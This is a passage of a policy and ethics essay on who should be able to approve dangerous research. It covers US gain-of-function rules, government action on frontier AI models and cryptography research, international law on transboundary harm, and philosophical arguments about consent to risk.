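A bill before Congress would turn the recommendation into a decision. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, with nine members appointed by the president. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would bar any agency from funding high-risk life-science research without the board's approval.

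| | Review body (July 2026 policy) | Board (Risky Research Review Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Federal funding agencies | Congress, by statute |
| Members | Officials and experts in many fields | Nine US citizens, chosen by the president |
| Power over federal funding | Recommends | Decides by majority vote |
| Who settles whether work is dangerous | The funding agency | The board |
| Time for a normal review | 90 days where practicable | 120 days |

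The board would also set minimum safety precautions for each project, and agency staff would not be allowed to try to influence its decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for separating the board from the agencies. NIH exists to support research, and Heritage wants final approval to come from people without an agency's biases or a financial interest.

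The bill would end the funding agencies' control, but its membership rules would give other scientists more power than that argument might suggest. Five of the nine members would be life scientists from outside government. They would form a majority, so they could approve a project even if the two security experts and the biosafety expert all objected. The executive director would also have to be a distinguished life scientist. The bill reserves no seat for an ethicist or a member of the public.

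Congress has been slow to act on the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reports that a Senate committee approved it 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but that it never reached a floor vote. The committee approved it again in July 2025, 11 to 2, and sent it to the full Senate that September. No floor vote seems to have followed. The executive branch has therefore written the rules largely by itself. This is quicker, but it makes the rules easier for the next president to reverse.

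### Vague rules and wide discretion

Scientists who disagree about how dangerous this research is have criticized the same policy. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quoted Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage any research connected with infectious disease.

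Gronvall's objection predates this policy. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), she argued that policymakers had muddled priorities, because the viruses evolving in nature are far more dangerous than the research. On this view, a country that restricts its virologists will be less ready for the next pandemic, and assessments of laboratory risk will leave out the resulting deaths. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

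Some campaigners for tighter control were pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the decision to judge borderline work case by case, because no list of forbidden experiments can cover everything biologists will think of.

Both he and Lipsitch have a point. A flexible definition can catch a new danger that a list would miss, but someone has to interpret it, and looser wording gives that person more discretion. The July policy covers experiments that could have "significant negative societal consequences", which include both an uncontrolled outbreak and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Under that wording, a cautious official could stop a great deal of ordinary veterinary research, while a lenient one could allow most of the research that worries Lipsitch. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk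 Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt objective, published criteria. That would help voters as well as scientists, because both could compare an official's decisions with a known standard.

Gronvall and Segal mainly object to the government's decision, and they could accept its authority while thinking it chose badly. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, raised the question of authority more directly in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). She asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

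### What the policy does not reach

The July ban covers only federal money, so laboratories that take none can continue the research. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must look for dangerous projects paid for by others and report them to their main federal funder once a year. The government urges them to stop such projects, but the policy does not itself forbid the work. Under the policy, the government treats the reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so people living nearby may never hear of them.

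Congress could extend the government's reach to privately funded research without outlawing any of it. GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would ban federal research grants to any institution conducting certain gain-of-function work. Few universities would risk all their federal grants for one privately funded experiment, but the ban wouldn't affect a company that doesn't want grants.

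The policy's definition of potential danger leaves a less obvious gap. Research "has the potential" for a harmful result only if experts would expect that result with a non-trivial likelihood, so results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This rule spares scientists from assessing every remote possibility, and without something like it the paperwork might overwhelm the system. But catastrophic tail risks are by definition unlikely. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a strain that would kill 10 million people if it escaped, and such a strain has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping. The expected toll is 10 deaths, yet an expert could honestly call the result highly unlikely and leave the experiment out of the review.

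### A partial veto over laboratories abroad

The July policy presents foreigners mainly as a source of danger. The government stresses that risky research could endanger Americans. It bans funding for research in "countries of concern" and requires scientists to disclose their foreign collaborators. The review does not require American officials to tell another government about a dangerous project in the United States. People abroad still benefit if the policy prevents a pandemic, and the health department has urged other governments to end this research too. The policy leaves open what else, if anything, the United States owes them.

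American officials gain some control over work in other countries. Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi depends on NIH money for a study of a dangerous virus. NIH officials, consulting the Secretary of State where appropriate, must check that the laboratory meets US safety standards. If they decide that it does not, they withhold the money, and the study stops unless somebody else pays. Kenya could also ban the study, but its officials have no equivalent power over a study in Boston, even if an accident there could kill just as many Kenyans.

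This is a partial veto, because it works only on people who need the money. NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so that includes many laboratories. American safety standards may well protect a foreign laboratory's neighbours too. But the government loses this power wherever it refuses to fund anything. By banning grants to countries of concern, officials avoid paying for dangerous research there, but they can no longer attach conditions to it. Some of the researchers in Undark's account also complained that tighter American rules would hold back American science in response to alleged lapses thousands of miles away.

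### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

American officials have moved much faster on AI. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes the executive order of 2 June 2026, which told national security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Conner's October article in Lawfare, which recounts the episode, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic returned the models to the market on 1 July.

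OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company accepted this as the best route to a wider release, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

A defender of government authority would see this as roughly how things should work. If a model really could help people break into hospitals and power grids, a decision within days is worth far more than a perfect policy fourteen months later. No voluntary pledge could guarantee that a company would withdraw a profitable product. Anthropic itself agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

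The company and many others objected to the way officials had done it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank with very different politics, likewise called it voluntary in name only. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rules.

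Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises a more serious suspicion, that officials were punishing Anthropic instead of responding to a danger. The company and the administration had been in conflict for almost a year over safeguards on military uses of Claude. The suspicion may be unfair, but the test is classified and the framework is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the decision with a stated rule or easily tell a justified emergency measure from a political one.

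This weakens the democratic argument more than the practical one. The June order showed that a government can compel a powerful company to act quickly. But voters can judge officials only if they know what the officials decided and why, and they have learned less about decisions on AI than they could about decisions on pathogen research. A government that acted under a published law and gave its reasons afterwards would have a much better claim to decide for its citizens.

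### The request to pause cryptography research

The June measures concerned finished products. By December 2026 the government was also trying to influence what research AI companies did. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), adds that the agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

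Cryptography protects bank payments, medical records and private messages worldwide, often with the same methods. A serious weakness could therefore harm people in every country, most of whom have no connection with either company. The NSA has good reasons to want caution. It knows which important systems depend on a vulnerable method, and a small group can keep the weakness secret while engineers replace that method.

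However, the agency has mixed interests, because it also collects intelligence by reading other people's communications, and an unrepaired weakness can help it do that. An American might trust the NSA to balance these interests well for the United States, but a citizen of a country it spies on has much less reason to.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Their response addressed some of the agency's concern about secrecy, but they announced no pause and kept the decision about whether to continue.

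An order would have raised a harder legal problem. The Atomic Energy Act lets the US government classify sensitive nuclear research, but the US Constitution protects scientific papers as a form of speech. A similar system for AI or cryptography would probably require officials to block papers before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. A government therefore has less power to restrict ideas than to restrict grants or products.

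The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research at all. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure of weaknesses, but pointed out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If researchers elsewhere are close to the same results, a pause in two American companies gives everyone else less warning. The NSA could still be right if the companies are years ahead of their rivals, because engineers would then have time to replace the weak methods quietly. But neither the agency nor the companies can be sure how far foreign researchers have got.

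## What a host state owes to people in other countries

The American pathogen policy does not require officials to tell other governments about a dangerous project in the United States, but general international law sometimes does. A state that hosts hazardous work must try to prevent serious harm abroad, assess the risk beforehand, and notify and consult the states the work might harm. It does not ordinarily need their agreement to proceed.

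Governments owe these duties mainly to one another. A nurse in Peru who fears a laboratory in another country can make little use of them unless her own government takes up the matter.

### The Lake Lanoux arbitration

The classic argument against a veto comes from a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux, which lies in the French Pyrenees and drains into the Carol, a river that flows into Spain. France wanted to dam the lake, send its water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity, and return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel before Spanish farmers needed it. Spain argued that France needed Spanish consent to begin.

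In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), five arbitrators rejected the argument that France needed Spain's consent to act on French territory. A duty to obtain consent would restrict a state's authority over its own territory, so they wanted clear and convincing evidence that the duty existed. If the two governments failed to agree, it would also let Spain block France with any objection, however arbitrary. The arbitrators called this a "right of veto" and found no custom that supported it. France did have to negotiate in good faith, and they thought a state could face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

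Spain also feared that France might one day use the works to cut off its water. The arbitrators replied that modern technology had given people many tools they could misuse, and that states had not so far needed permission to possess them from those they might threaten. This was a sweeping claim to make in 1957, when nuclear weapons already existed. But the arbitrators also noted that Spain had not clearly claimed that the works posed an "abnormal risk". A government worried about a laboratory-made pandemic would make that claim, which the award does not rule out.

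The arbitrators had another reason to trust France. If France cut off the Carol, it would dry out French farms too and expose itself to "formidable reprisals" along the whole border. This reasoning applies poorly to research, because Peru has no comparable leverage over a laboratory in Boston.

France and Spain reached a deal on 12 July 1958, eight months after Spain lost the case (Oregon State University, *Agreement between the government of the French Republic and the Spanish government*, 1958). Its preamble refers to proposals France made during the 1955 talks (International Water Law Project, *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*). France had originally planned to return only part of the water, but by the time of the arbitration it was offering to return all of it, with a guaranteed minimum flow. Spanish pressure may not fully explain this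 change, because the French electricity company had suggested full return in 1950.

### The 2001 articles, applied to a laboratory

The most detailed account of a host state's duties is *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, who led the final stage of the drafting, recalls that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of the articles (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). In 2015 the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them, and none seems to have been adopted since.

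The articles therefore bind nobody by themselves. But some of the duties in them are also customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, recognised the duty to prevent harm abroad in 1996. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it added that a state whose assessment confirms a significant risk must notify and consult the state at risk, if that is necessary to decide on precautions. The articles' detailed timetable doesn't have the same force.

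The imaginary laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills 10 million people. Suppose it is a thousand kilometres from the nearest border and the host state follows the articles exactly.

The articles define risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the host and the affected state need not share a border. The drafters wanted governments to consider probability and severity together. The laboratory should qualify, since 96 of the 100 expected deaths would occur outside a host country with 4% of the world's population. But the articles put no number on "low", so a host could argue that 1 in 100,000 is too remote to count. Even so, a project that escapes American review because disaster is highly unlikely might still meet the international definition.

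The harm must also follow physically from the activity. In the International Law Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover an accidental explosion but not a later decision to use the weapons in war. By that logic, they cover the escape of a virus from a laboratory, but probably not an attack by a terrorist who copied the laboratory's published results. It is less clear whether they cover AI. A system that shut down foreign power stations would do physical damage, but lawyers could dispute whether training it was the kind of physical activity the drafters meant.

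The host must also require its own **authorisation** for any activity within the definition, no matter who pays, and must review permits it has already given. This requirement is broader than the American ban, which covers only federally funded work.

Before giving permission, the host needs an **assessment** of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The articles don't prescribe its contents. Normally the operator writes it and the government chooses an authority to evaluate it, so the laboratory would estimate the odds of its own accident. The later steps depend heavily on that estimate, because the host has to notify other states only if the assessment indicates a significant risk.

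If the assessment finds a risk to other states, the next step is **notification**. The host sends the assessment and the technical information behind it to every state likely to be affected, then waits up to six months for replies before deciding whether to allow the work. For a dam, the host might have to notify only one or two states, but for the laboratory it would have to notify all 192 other members of the United Nations.

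A host state could easily write to 192 other states. The drafters also suggested that states could exchange information through an international organisation when many of them are affected, although they were discussing work already under way and expected most cases to involve only a few states. The World Health Organization would be the natural choice for a pathogen. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a host may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided it shares as much as it can, such as a general description of the danger. With pathogen research, the host could withhold most of what a foreign scientist would need to check the risk estimate.

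The host is also supposed to inform the people at risk, including those abroad, and find out what they think. For this laboratory, that means about eight billion people. Governments may choose how to inform and consult them.

Any affected state can then ask for **consultation**. The states try to agree on precautions that strike "an equitable balance of interests", taking into account the size of the risk, the importance of the activity to the host, the cost of prevention and whether the host could get the same benefit more safely. Suppose, as before, that the host expects to save 20 of its own citizens, while the other 192 states bear 96 expected deaths, an average of half a death each. In nearly every separate consultation, the host's benefit looks far larger than the other state's risk, even though the total risk abroad is almost five times the benefit.

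A conscientious host would add up the losses across all affected states, which the articles allow because their definition of an affected state can include several at once. But the articles don't assign anyone else to check the total. The International Law Commission recorded that, when the General Assembly's legal committee raised the question of whether balancing interests diluted the duty of prevention, the special rapporteur thought it merely defined the duty in a way both sides could accept. That is a fair answer for two neighbours, but it is weaker when 193 states are involved.

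**When talks fail**, the host may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. The drafters reasoned that any other rule would give those states a veto. If a dispute about the articles continues for six months and the parties can't agree on how to settle it, any of them can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. The host can't block the commission by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General would then appoint an outside commissioner. The host must consider the commission's findings in good faith but doesn't have to follow them.

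The membership rules would be unworkable for a worldwide risk. Normally each side names one commissioner and those two choose a neutral chair. If the states on one side can't agree on a shared commissioner, each may name its own, and the other side may name an equal number. If 192 states objected, the commission could have 385 members.

A government that was not notified can ask the host to reconsider whether it has a duty to notify, if it has reasonable grounds and explains them in writing. A host that still sees no such duty must give written reasons and, if those don't satisfy the other government, hold talks. During the talks it must reduce the risk on request and, "where appropriate", suspend the work for a reasonable period. This suspension is the closest the articles come to letting an outsider stop the work, but it is temporary and helps only a government that has learned of the laboratory.

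### What Argentina won in the Pulp Mills case

A host state that skips required notice and negotiation may face little penalty. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, even though a 1975 treaty required it to inform a joint river commission first, then notify Argentina and negotiate. The International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to 1 in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) that Uruguay had broken these procedural duties, but found by 11 votes to 3 that it had not broken its duties to protect the river.

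Argentina wanted the court to order the removal of the one mill then operating and to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming. The court refused both, holding that Uruguay had been free to build once the negotiating period ended in February 2006 and that the court's declaration of a breach was sufficient satisfaction. The mill, one of the largest in the world, had been making pulp since November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

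That was a reasonable result for a factory that had not been shown to damage the river. The same result would be a poor deterrent where there is a small chance of catastrophe, because nearly every breach would end harmlessly. A host that told nobody about the imaginary laboratory would escape disaster 99,999 times in 100,000, and in those cases the worst it could expect from a similar court is a declaration that it had acted wrongly.

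The International Court of Justice's judgment did strengthen the duty of assessment by holding that general international law, and not only the river treaty, requires an environmental impact assessment for activities that may cause significant harm across a border. But the court left each state's own law to determine what the assessment must contain. It also found that none of the instruments Argentina had cited, including the 2001 article on informing the public, created a duty to consult the people living nearby, although Uruguay had consulted them.

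### The 2025 climate opinion

Pulp Mills concerned two states and one river, but in July 2025 the same court issued an advisory opinion on climate change, which affects every country. The judges concluded that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate system, and that states must meet a "stringent" standard of diligence. They also held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate. A state can therefore object to a breach even if it has suffered no special injury, although it can't claim compensation for itself on that basis.

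This removes one of the difficulties with the laboratory, since nobody would have to work out which countries had the best claim to complain. But it doesn't give any of them a veto, and an advisory opinion isn't binding. The judges were also dealing with greenhouse gases, so their reasoning would apply most easily to solar geoengineering, which would act on the same climate system. To apply it to a pandemic, a lawyer would have to argue that human health deserves the same treatment as the atmosphere, which seems morally obvious but is legally unsettled.

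### Treaties that ask for consent

States can agree to stricter rules by treaty, and have done so for some genetically modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 under the UN's biodiversity convention, has a procedure called *advance informed agreement*. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release in another country, the exporter must notify that country's government, which can approve the import, attach conditions or refuse. If the government doesn't reply, that does not count as consent. When the science is uncertain, the government can refuse without proving that the organism is dangerous.

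This gives the importing country's government a real veto, but only over organisms that someone deliberately sends there. The procedure doesn't cover organisms that stay in the host state's laboratories. If one escapes across a border, the host must notify the countries affected, but by then they can no longer refuse it. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, judged the protocol too focused on trade to regulate dangerous bioengineering. They thought other treaties left gaps too. The biodiversity convention obliges states to control the risks of modified organisms but doesn't require secure laboratories or safety training, and the Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for peaceful purposes.

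In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on *gene drives*, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population over many generations. They called on governments to consider releasing organisms with gene drives, even as an experiment, only after assessing the risks and putting precautions in place. They also asked for the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

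That request applies only "where appropriate" and in accordance with national circumstances and law. The consent need only be "sought or obtained", so a government could ask a community, be refused, and still claim to have followed the decision. The text also gives neighbouring states no say, although a modified mosquito could easily fly across a border.

| Instrument | Whose agreement it calls for | For what | How binding it is |
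|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 articles | The host state's only | Hazardous activities in general | Not a treaty, though some of the duties are customary law |
| Cartagena Protocol | The importing state's government | First import of a living modified organism for release | Binding on its members, which do not include the United States |
| 2018 gene-drive decision | Indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected | Release of gene-drive organisms, including experiments | Not binding, and heavily qualified |

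Neither the protocol nor the decision would give anyone abroad a veto over the imaginary laboratory. Both deal mainly with planned releases of organisms, where the release site is known and people there can be consulted.

### The Nuclear Tests cases

A state without a veto can try going to court. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The main test site, Mururoa, was about 6,000 km from the Australian mainland, but fallout was reaching both countries.

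France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In June the judges issued an interim order telling France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the cases continued. France tested again that summer and in 1974. During 1974 its president and ministers announced that it would move its tests underground after that year's series. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. The judges said the two countries had now got what they wanted, so there was no dispute left to decide.

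France ignored the order that Australia and New Zealand had obtained from the court, but it kept its later promise. The court never ruled on whether a state may spread fallout over its neighbours. It held that the promise was binding because of good faith, and the International Law Commission later cited the case to show that this principle applies even to declarations a state makes on its own. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to France's promise, because France also faced diplomatic protests and trade-union boycotts. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the judges refused because the original judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere.

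The International Court of Justice ruled in 2001 that its interim orders are legally binding, which would help a state worried about a laboratory today. To get an order, the state would still have to show an urgent risk of irreparable harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of such harm could easily fail that test, much as the fears about the Large Hadron Collider failed in the American courts.

The International Court of Justice might never hear such a case, because it can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974, during the Nuclear Tests cases. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain now has a general acceptance in force. A government worried about an American or Chinese laboratory would need the host state's permission to sue, unless a particular treaty gave the court jurisdiction.

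### For and against consultation without a veto

The 2001 articles stop at consultation for good reasons. The stated aim of an earlier version, according to Pemmaraju, was to make it easier to carry on activities that do society more good than harm, rather than to prohibit them. Many developing countries also wanted room to industrialise. If each of 192 governments could stop a vaccine laboratory, one might do so over a trade dispute. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators had already worried that a state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith.

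Consultation can also improve a project. The International Law Commission pointed out that an affected state may know best which features of an activity would harm it most. For example, a country with few hospital beds could tell the host that an outbreak would kill far more people there than estimated in the assessment. A host that receives such a warning in writing will find it harder to claim it didn't know the risk if the outbreak happens.

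The law has also become somewhat tougher on hosts that skip the talks. The first lead drafter, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that other states should have no right of action just because a host failed to follow the procedures. His successor dropped that sentence from the draft but still thought other states should get redress only if harm resulted. In Pulp Mills, the judges found Uruguay in breach even though Argentina had not proved any harm, but they were applying a treaty specific to that river.

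The problem is that the host state still judges its own case. Its officials decide whether the laboratory is dangerous enough to count, who evaluates the assessment, what to keep secret and how much weight to give foreign lives. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators accepted that each state judges its own position, reasonably and in good faith, and runs the risk that a court will later find it in the wrong. That is tolerable for a dam, since France could always have released more water or paid the farmers. But a ruling against the host after a pandemic has killed 10 million people would come far too late, even if it awarded compensation.

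A host could give up part of this power without giving anyone a veto. Johnson suggested that judges examine the reviewers instead of the science, and *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023) considers giving that job to an international agency. If such an agency did this before the host gave permission, the host would no longer decide alone whether its laboratory was safe enough that it need not tell other countries. The fact-finding commission in the 2001 articles could do some of the same work, but a state can demand one only after six months of deadlock.

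## The case for requiring the consent of those at risk

International law lets a host state hear every objection to dangerous research and then let the research proceed. People who think consent is necessary find this unacceptable, because a hearing does little for someone who objects and is then killed by the research. If a nurse in Peru does not want a foreign laboratory to risk her life, they think her refusal should be enough to stop the work.

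### The argument from rights

Medical researchers already work under a similar rule. They may not enrol a competent adult in a dangerous drug trial without her agreement, even if the trial might save thousands of lives, and she doesn't have to give a good reason for refusing. Enrolling her anyway would be using her for other people's ends.

The argument from rights holds that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. A man who fires a rifle across a busy street wrongs the people in it even if he hits nobody, because he has risked their lives without their consent. A laboratory that could start a pandemic wrongs far more people in the same way. On this view, such research should require permission from everyone it puts at risk, and any one of them could veto it.

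The host state's approval would not be enough, because officials in Washington, for example, can't waive a right that belongs to somebody in Lima. The American philosopher Robert Nozick held that people have rights before any government exists, and that these rights limit what governments may do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains.

A person can support a veto without believing in rights of this sort. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* argues that people usually know and care more than anyone else about what is good for them. A rule that lets them refuse may therefore do the most good in the long run, even if some refusals are mistakes.

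The purpose of the risk matters too. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) imagines a driver who speeds slightly, endangering pedestrians. Speeding seems right if a badly injured passenger needs treatment to avoid chronic pain, but wrong if the only aim is to heighten someone's pleasure. Knutsson doesn't rely on rights, but he thinks a grave risk is especially hard to justify when the people who face it haven't consented and only others stand to gain. Research on an urgently needed vaccine resembles the first case, while a dangerous experiment done mainly for prestige is closer to the second.

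### The paralysis problem

A driver on the way to hospital puts pedestrians at risk without their consent, but hardly anyone thinks the driver should stop to ask them. If every risk needed the agreement of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive, light a stove in a block of flats or go to work with a cold. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Vetoes can also conflict. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) describes a man in an upstairs flat. If he goes out driving, he slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian, and if he stays at home, he slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse and kill the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto.

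A defender of rights can answer that research is different, because a laboratory can always do nothing. People may then die of a disease that the work would have helped to cure, but the laboratory hasn't killed them. This reply depends on a sharp moral line between causing deaths and failing to prevent them, and anyone who rejects that line will think that vetoing research can kill people too.

Suppose a research project has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 80 million people, 1% of the world's population. The expected toll is 80 deaths, and each person's chance of dying is 1 in 100 million. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, so the average American runs the same risk of being hit and killed by a car about every four hours. If everyone alive had a veto and only one person in a million used it, 8,000 people would veto the project.

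The obvious fix is to require consent only for risks above a certain size, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, reports that nobody has found a credible way to set that threshold. It also points out that a fixed threshold would ignore the benefits of the risky act. A threshold for each person's risk would also fail here, because any limit high enough to allow driving would allow the project, even with its 80 expected deaths.

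Nozick raised a further difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which applies if the threshold is based on expected harm instead of probability. Believers in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they can't easily say that some expected harms are too small to matter. If a life is worth $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use, a 1 in 100 million chance of death is an expected loss of ten cents, and the project is equivalent by that standard to taking ten cents from everyone on Earth.

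In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to save a rights-based theory by also considering the rights of people who impose risks, since they too have lives to lead. This seems sensible for driving, but it is less clear how much protection someone's wish to run one particular dangerous experiment deserves.

### Prohibition with compensation

Nozick did not think every risk needs consent. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks why a society shouldn't let people harm others whenever they pay full compensation, and then why it shouldn't forbid every harm the victim hasn't agreed to.

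Fear is one reason not to allow harm in exchange for payment. If a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. You might still think an acquaintance lucky if he collected $2,000 after slipping and breaking his arm, because he had no warning to fear. People who are threatened but never attacked also get no compensation for their fear. A second reason is that full compensation only leaves the victim as well off as before, while the person who harmed her keeps all the gain from a deal she had no chance to negotiate.

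Nozick rejects a ban on everything without consent because the people at risk may be impossible to identify, or very expensive to reach, and the act may be worth a great deal. He sees three options for a risky act:

1. Ban it, and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
2. Allow it if those responsible compensate the people they actually harm.
3. Allow it if those responsible compensate everyone who faced the risk.

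For the test project, the third option would cost $800 million at ten cents per person. A rich government could afford that, but delivering ten cents to each of eight billion people would cost far more than the payments. Nozick expected enormous costs of this kind. He also noticed that small harms are hard to pursue in court, because if a polluter does twenty cents' worth of damage to every American, no single victim will find it worth suing.

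The second option, compensation, fails because no laboratory could pay it. At $10 million each, compensation for 80 million deaths comes to $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The dead also can't collect the money. Nozick suggested that people could benefit while still alive by selling the right to any payment due after their death, but nobody would pay much for a claim that the laboratory could never meet.

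The remaining option is a ban, and Nozick thought that people who restrict others to protect themselves sometimes owe them compensation. A man with epilepsy who is barred from driving, for example, might never have hurt anyone, but now has to pay for taxis. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) describes how Nozick extended this idea to a dominant protection agency, his forerunner of the state, which may stop people from enforcing their own rights in dangerous ways if it compensates them. But he thought nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, or a manufacturer for stopping a very risky process that would have saved money. The test project looks more like that manufacturer's process than like driving to work, so its scientists could probably expect no compensation.

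This comes close to supporting a veto, but Nozick was uneasy about going so far, because a society that banned every activity whose risks people couldn't afford to cover would not be very free. He also saw that many acts could be frightening together even if each was too unlikely to do harm to frighten anyone by itself. Somebody then has to choose which acts to allow, and without a government nobody has the authority to do that. Countries are in roughly the same position, because no international body has the authority to tell a particular state to give up its share of the risky projects.

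### A fair exchange of risks

The legal scholar Charles Fried thought people would agree to share a pool of ordinary risks, with each person letting others endanger him a little in exchange for the freedom to endanger them. The idea fits driving well, although Nozick objected that a child killed by a car never gets the benefit of driving one.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson turns the idea of exchange into a stricter test. He starts from each person's right not to have others put them at risk. Others may override that right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Large benefits to society aren't enough, because somebody has to be able to show each person exposed, such as a nurse in Peru, how she benefits.

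Whether the test project passes depends on what counts as the system. If the system is this one project, and the benefits stay in the host state, a person living elsewhere faces a 1 in 100 million chance of death and gets nothing in return. If the system is medical research as a whole, she has probably already gained a great deal from vaccines that foreign laboratories developed. A government that wants approval will prefer the broader definition.

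Hansson's requirement that the system be equitable makes that argument harder to sustain. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Many of those countries also have no laboratories that could put Americans or Europeans at a comparable risk, so they have little to exchange. A host state could make the exchange fairer by guaranteeing every country a share of any resulting vaccine as soon as its own citizens receive it. This is the most practical of the philosophers' answers, because it gives negotiators something specific to ask for.

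But somebody else decides that the arrangement is good for the nurse, so she hasn't consented to it. She may also have sensible doubts about the estimates behind it. Ord and colleagues showed that the chance of a mistake can outweigh a very small calculated risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, yet he would still refuse if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. A person who turns down a one-in-a-million risk on similar grounds hasn't necessarily misunderstood the probability.

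### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed another way to justify an act to each person without getting their consent. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Objections come from individuals and can't be added together, so no number of people's headaches could outweigh one person's death.

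Contractualists disagree about when to compare the objections. Some look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, an approach they call *ex ante*. Suppose the test project is expected to save 800 lives, spread evenly across the world. Everyone then has a 1 in 10 million chance that it will save them and a 1 in 100 million chance that it will kill them. Nobody could reasonably reject that, and contractualists can explain why without needing everyone's actual consent.

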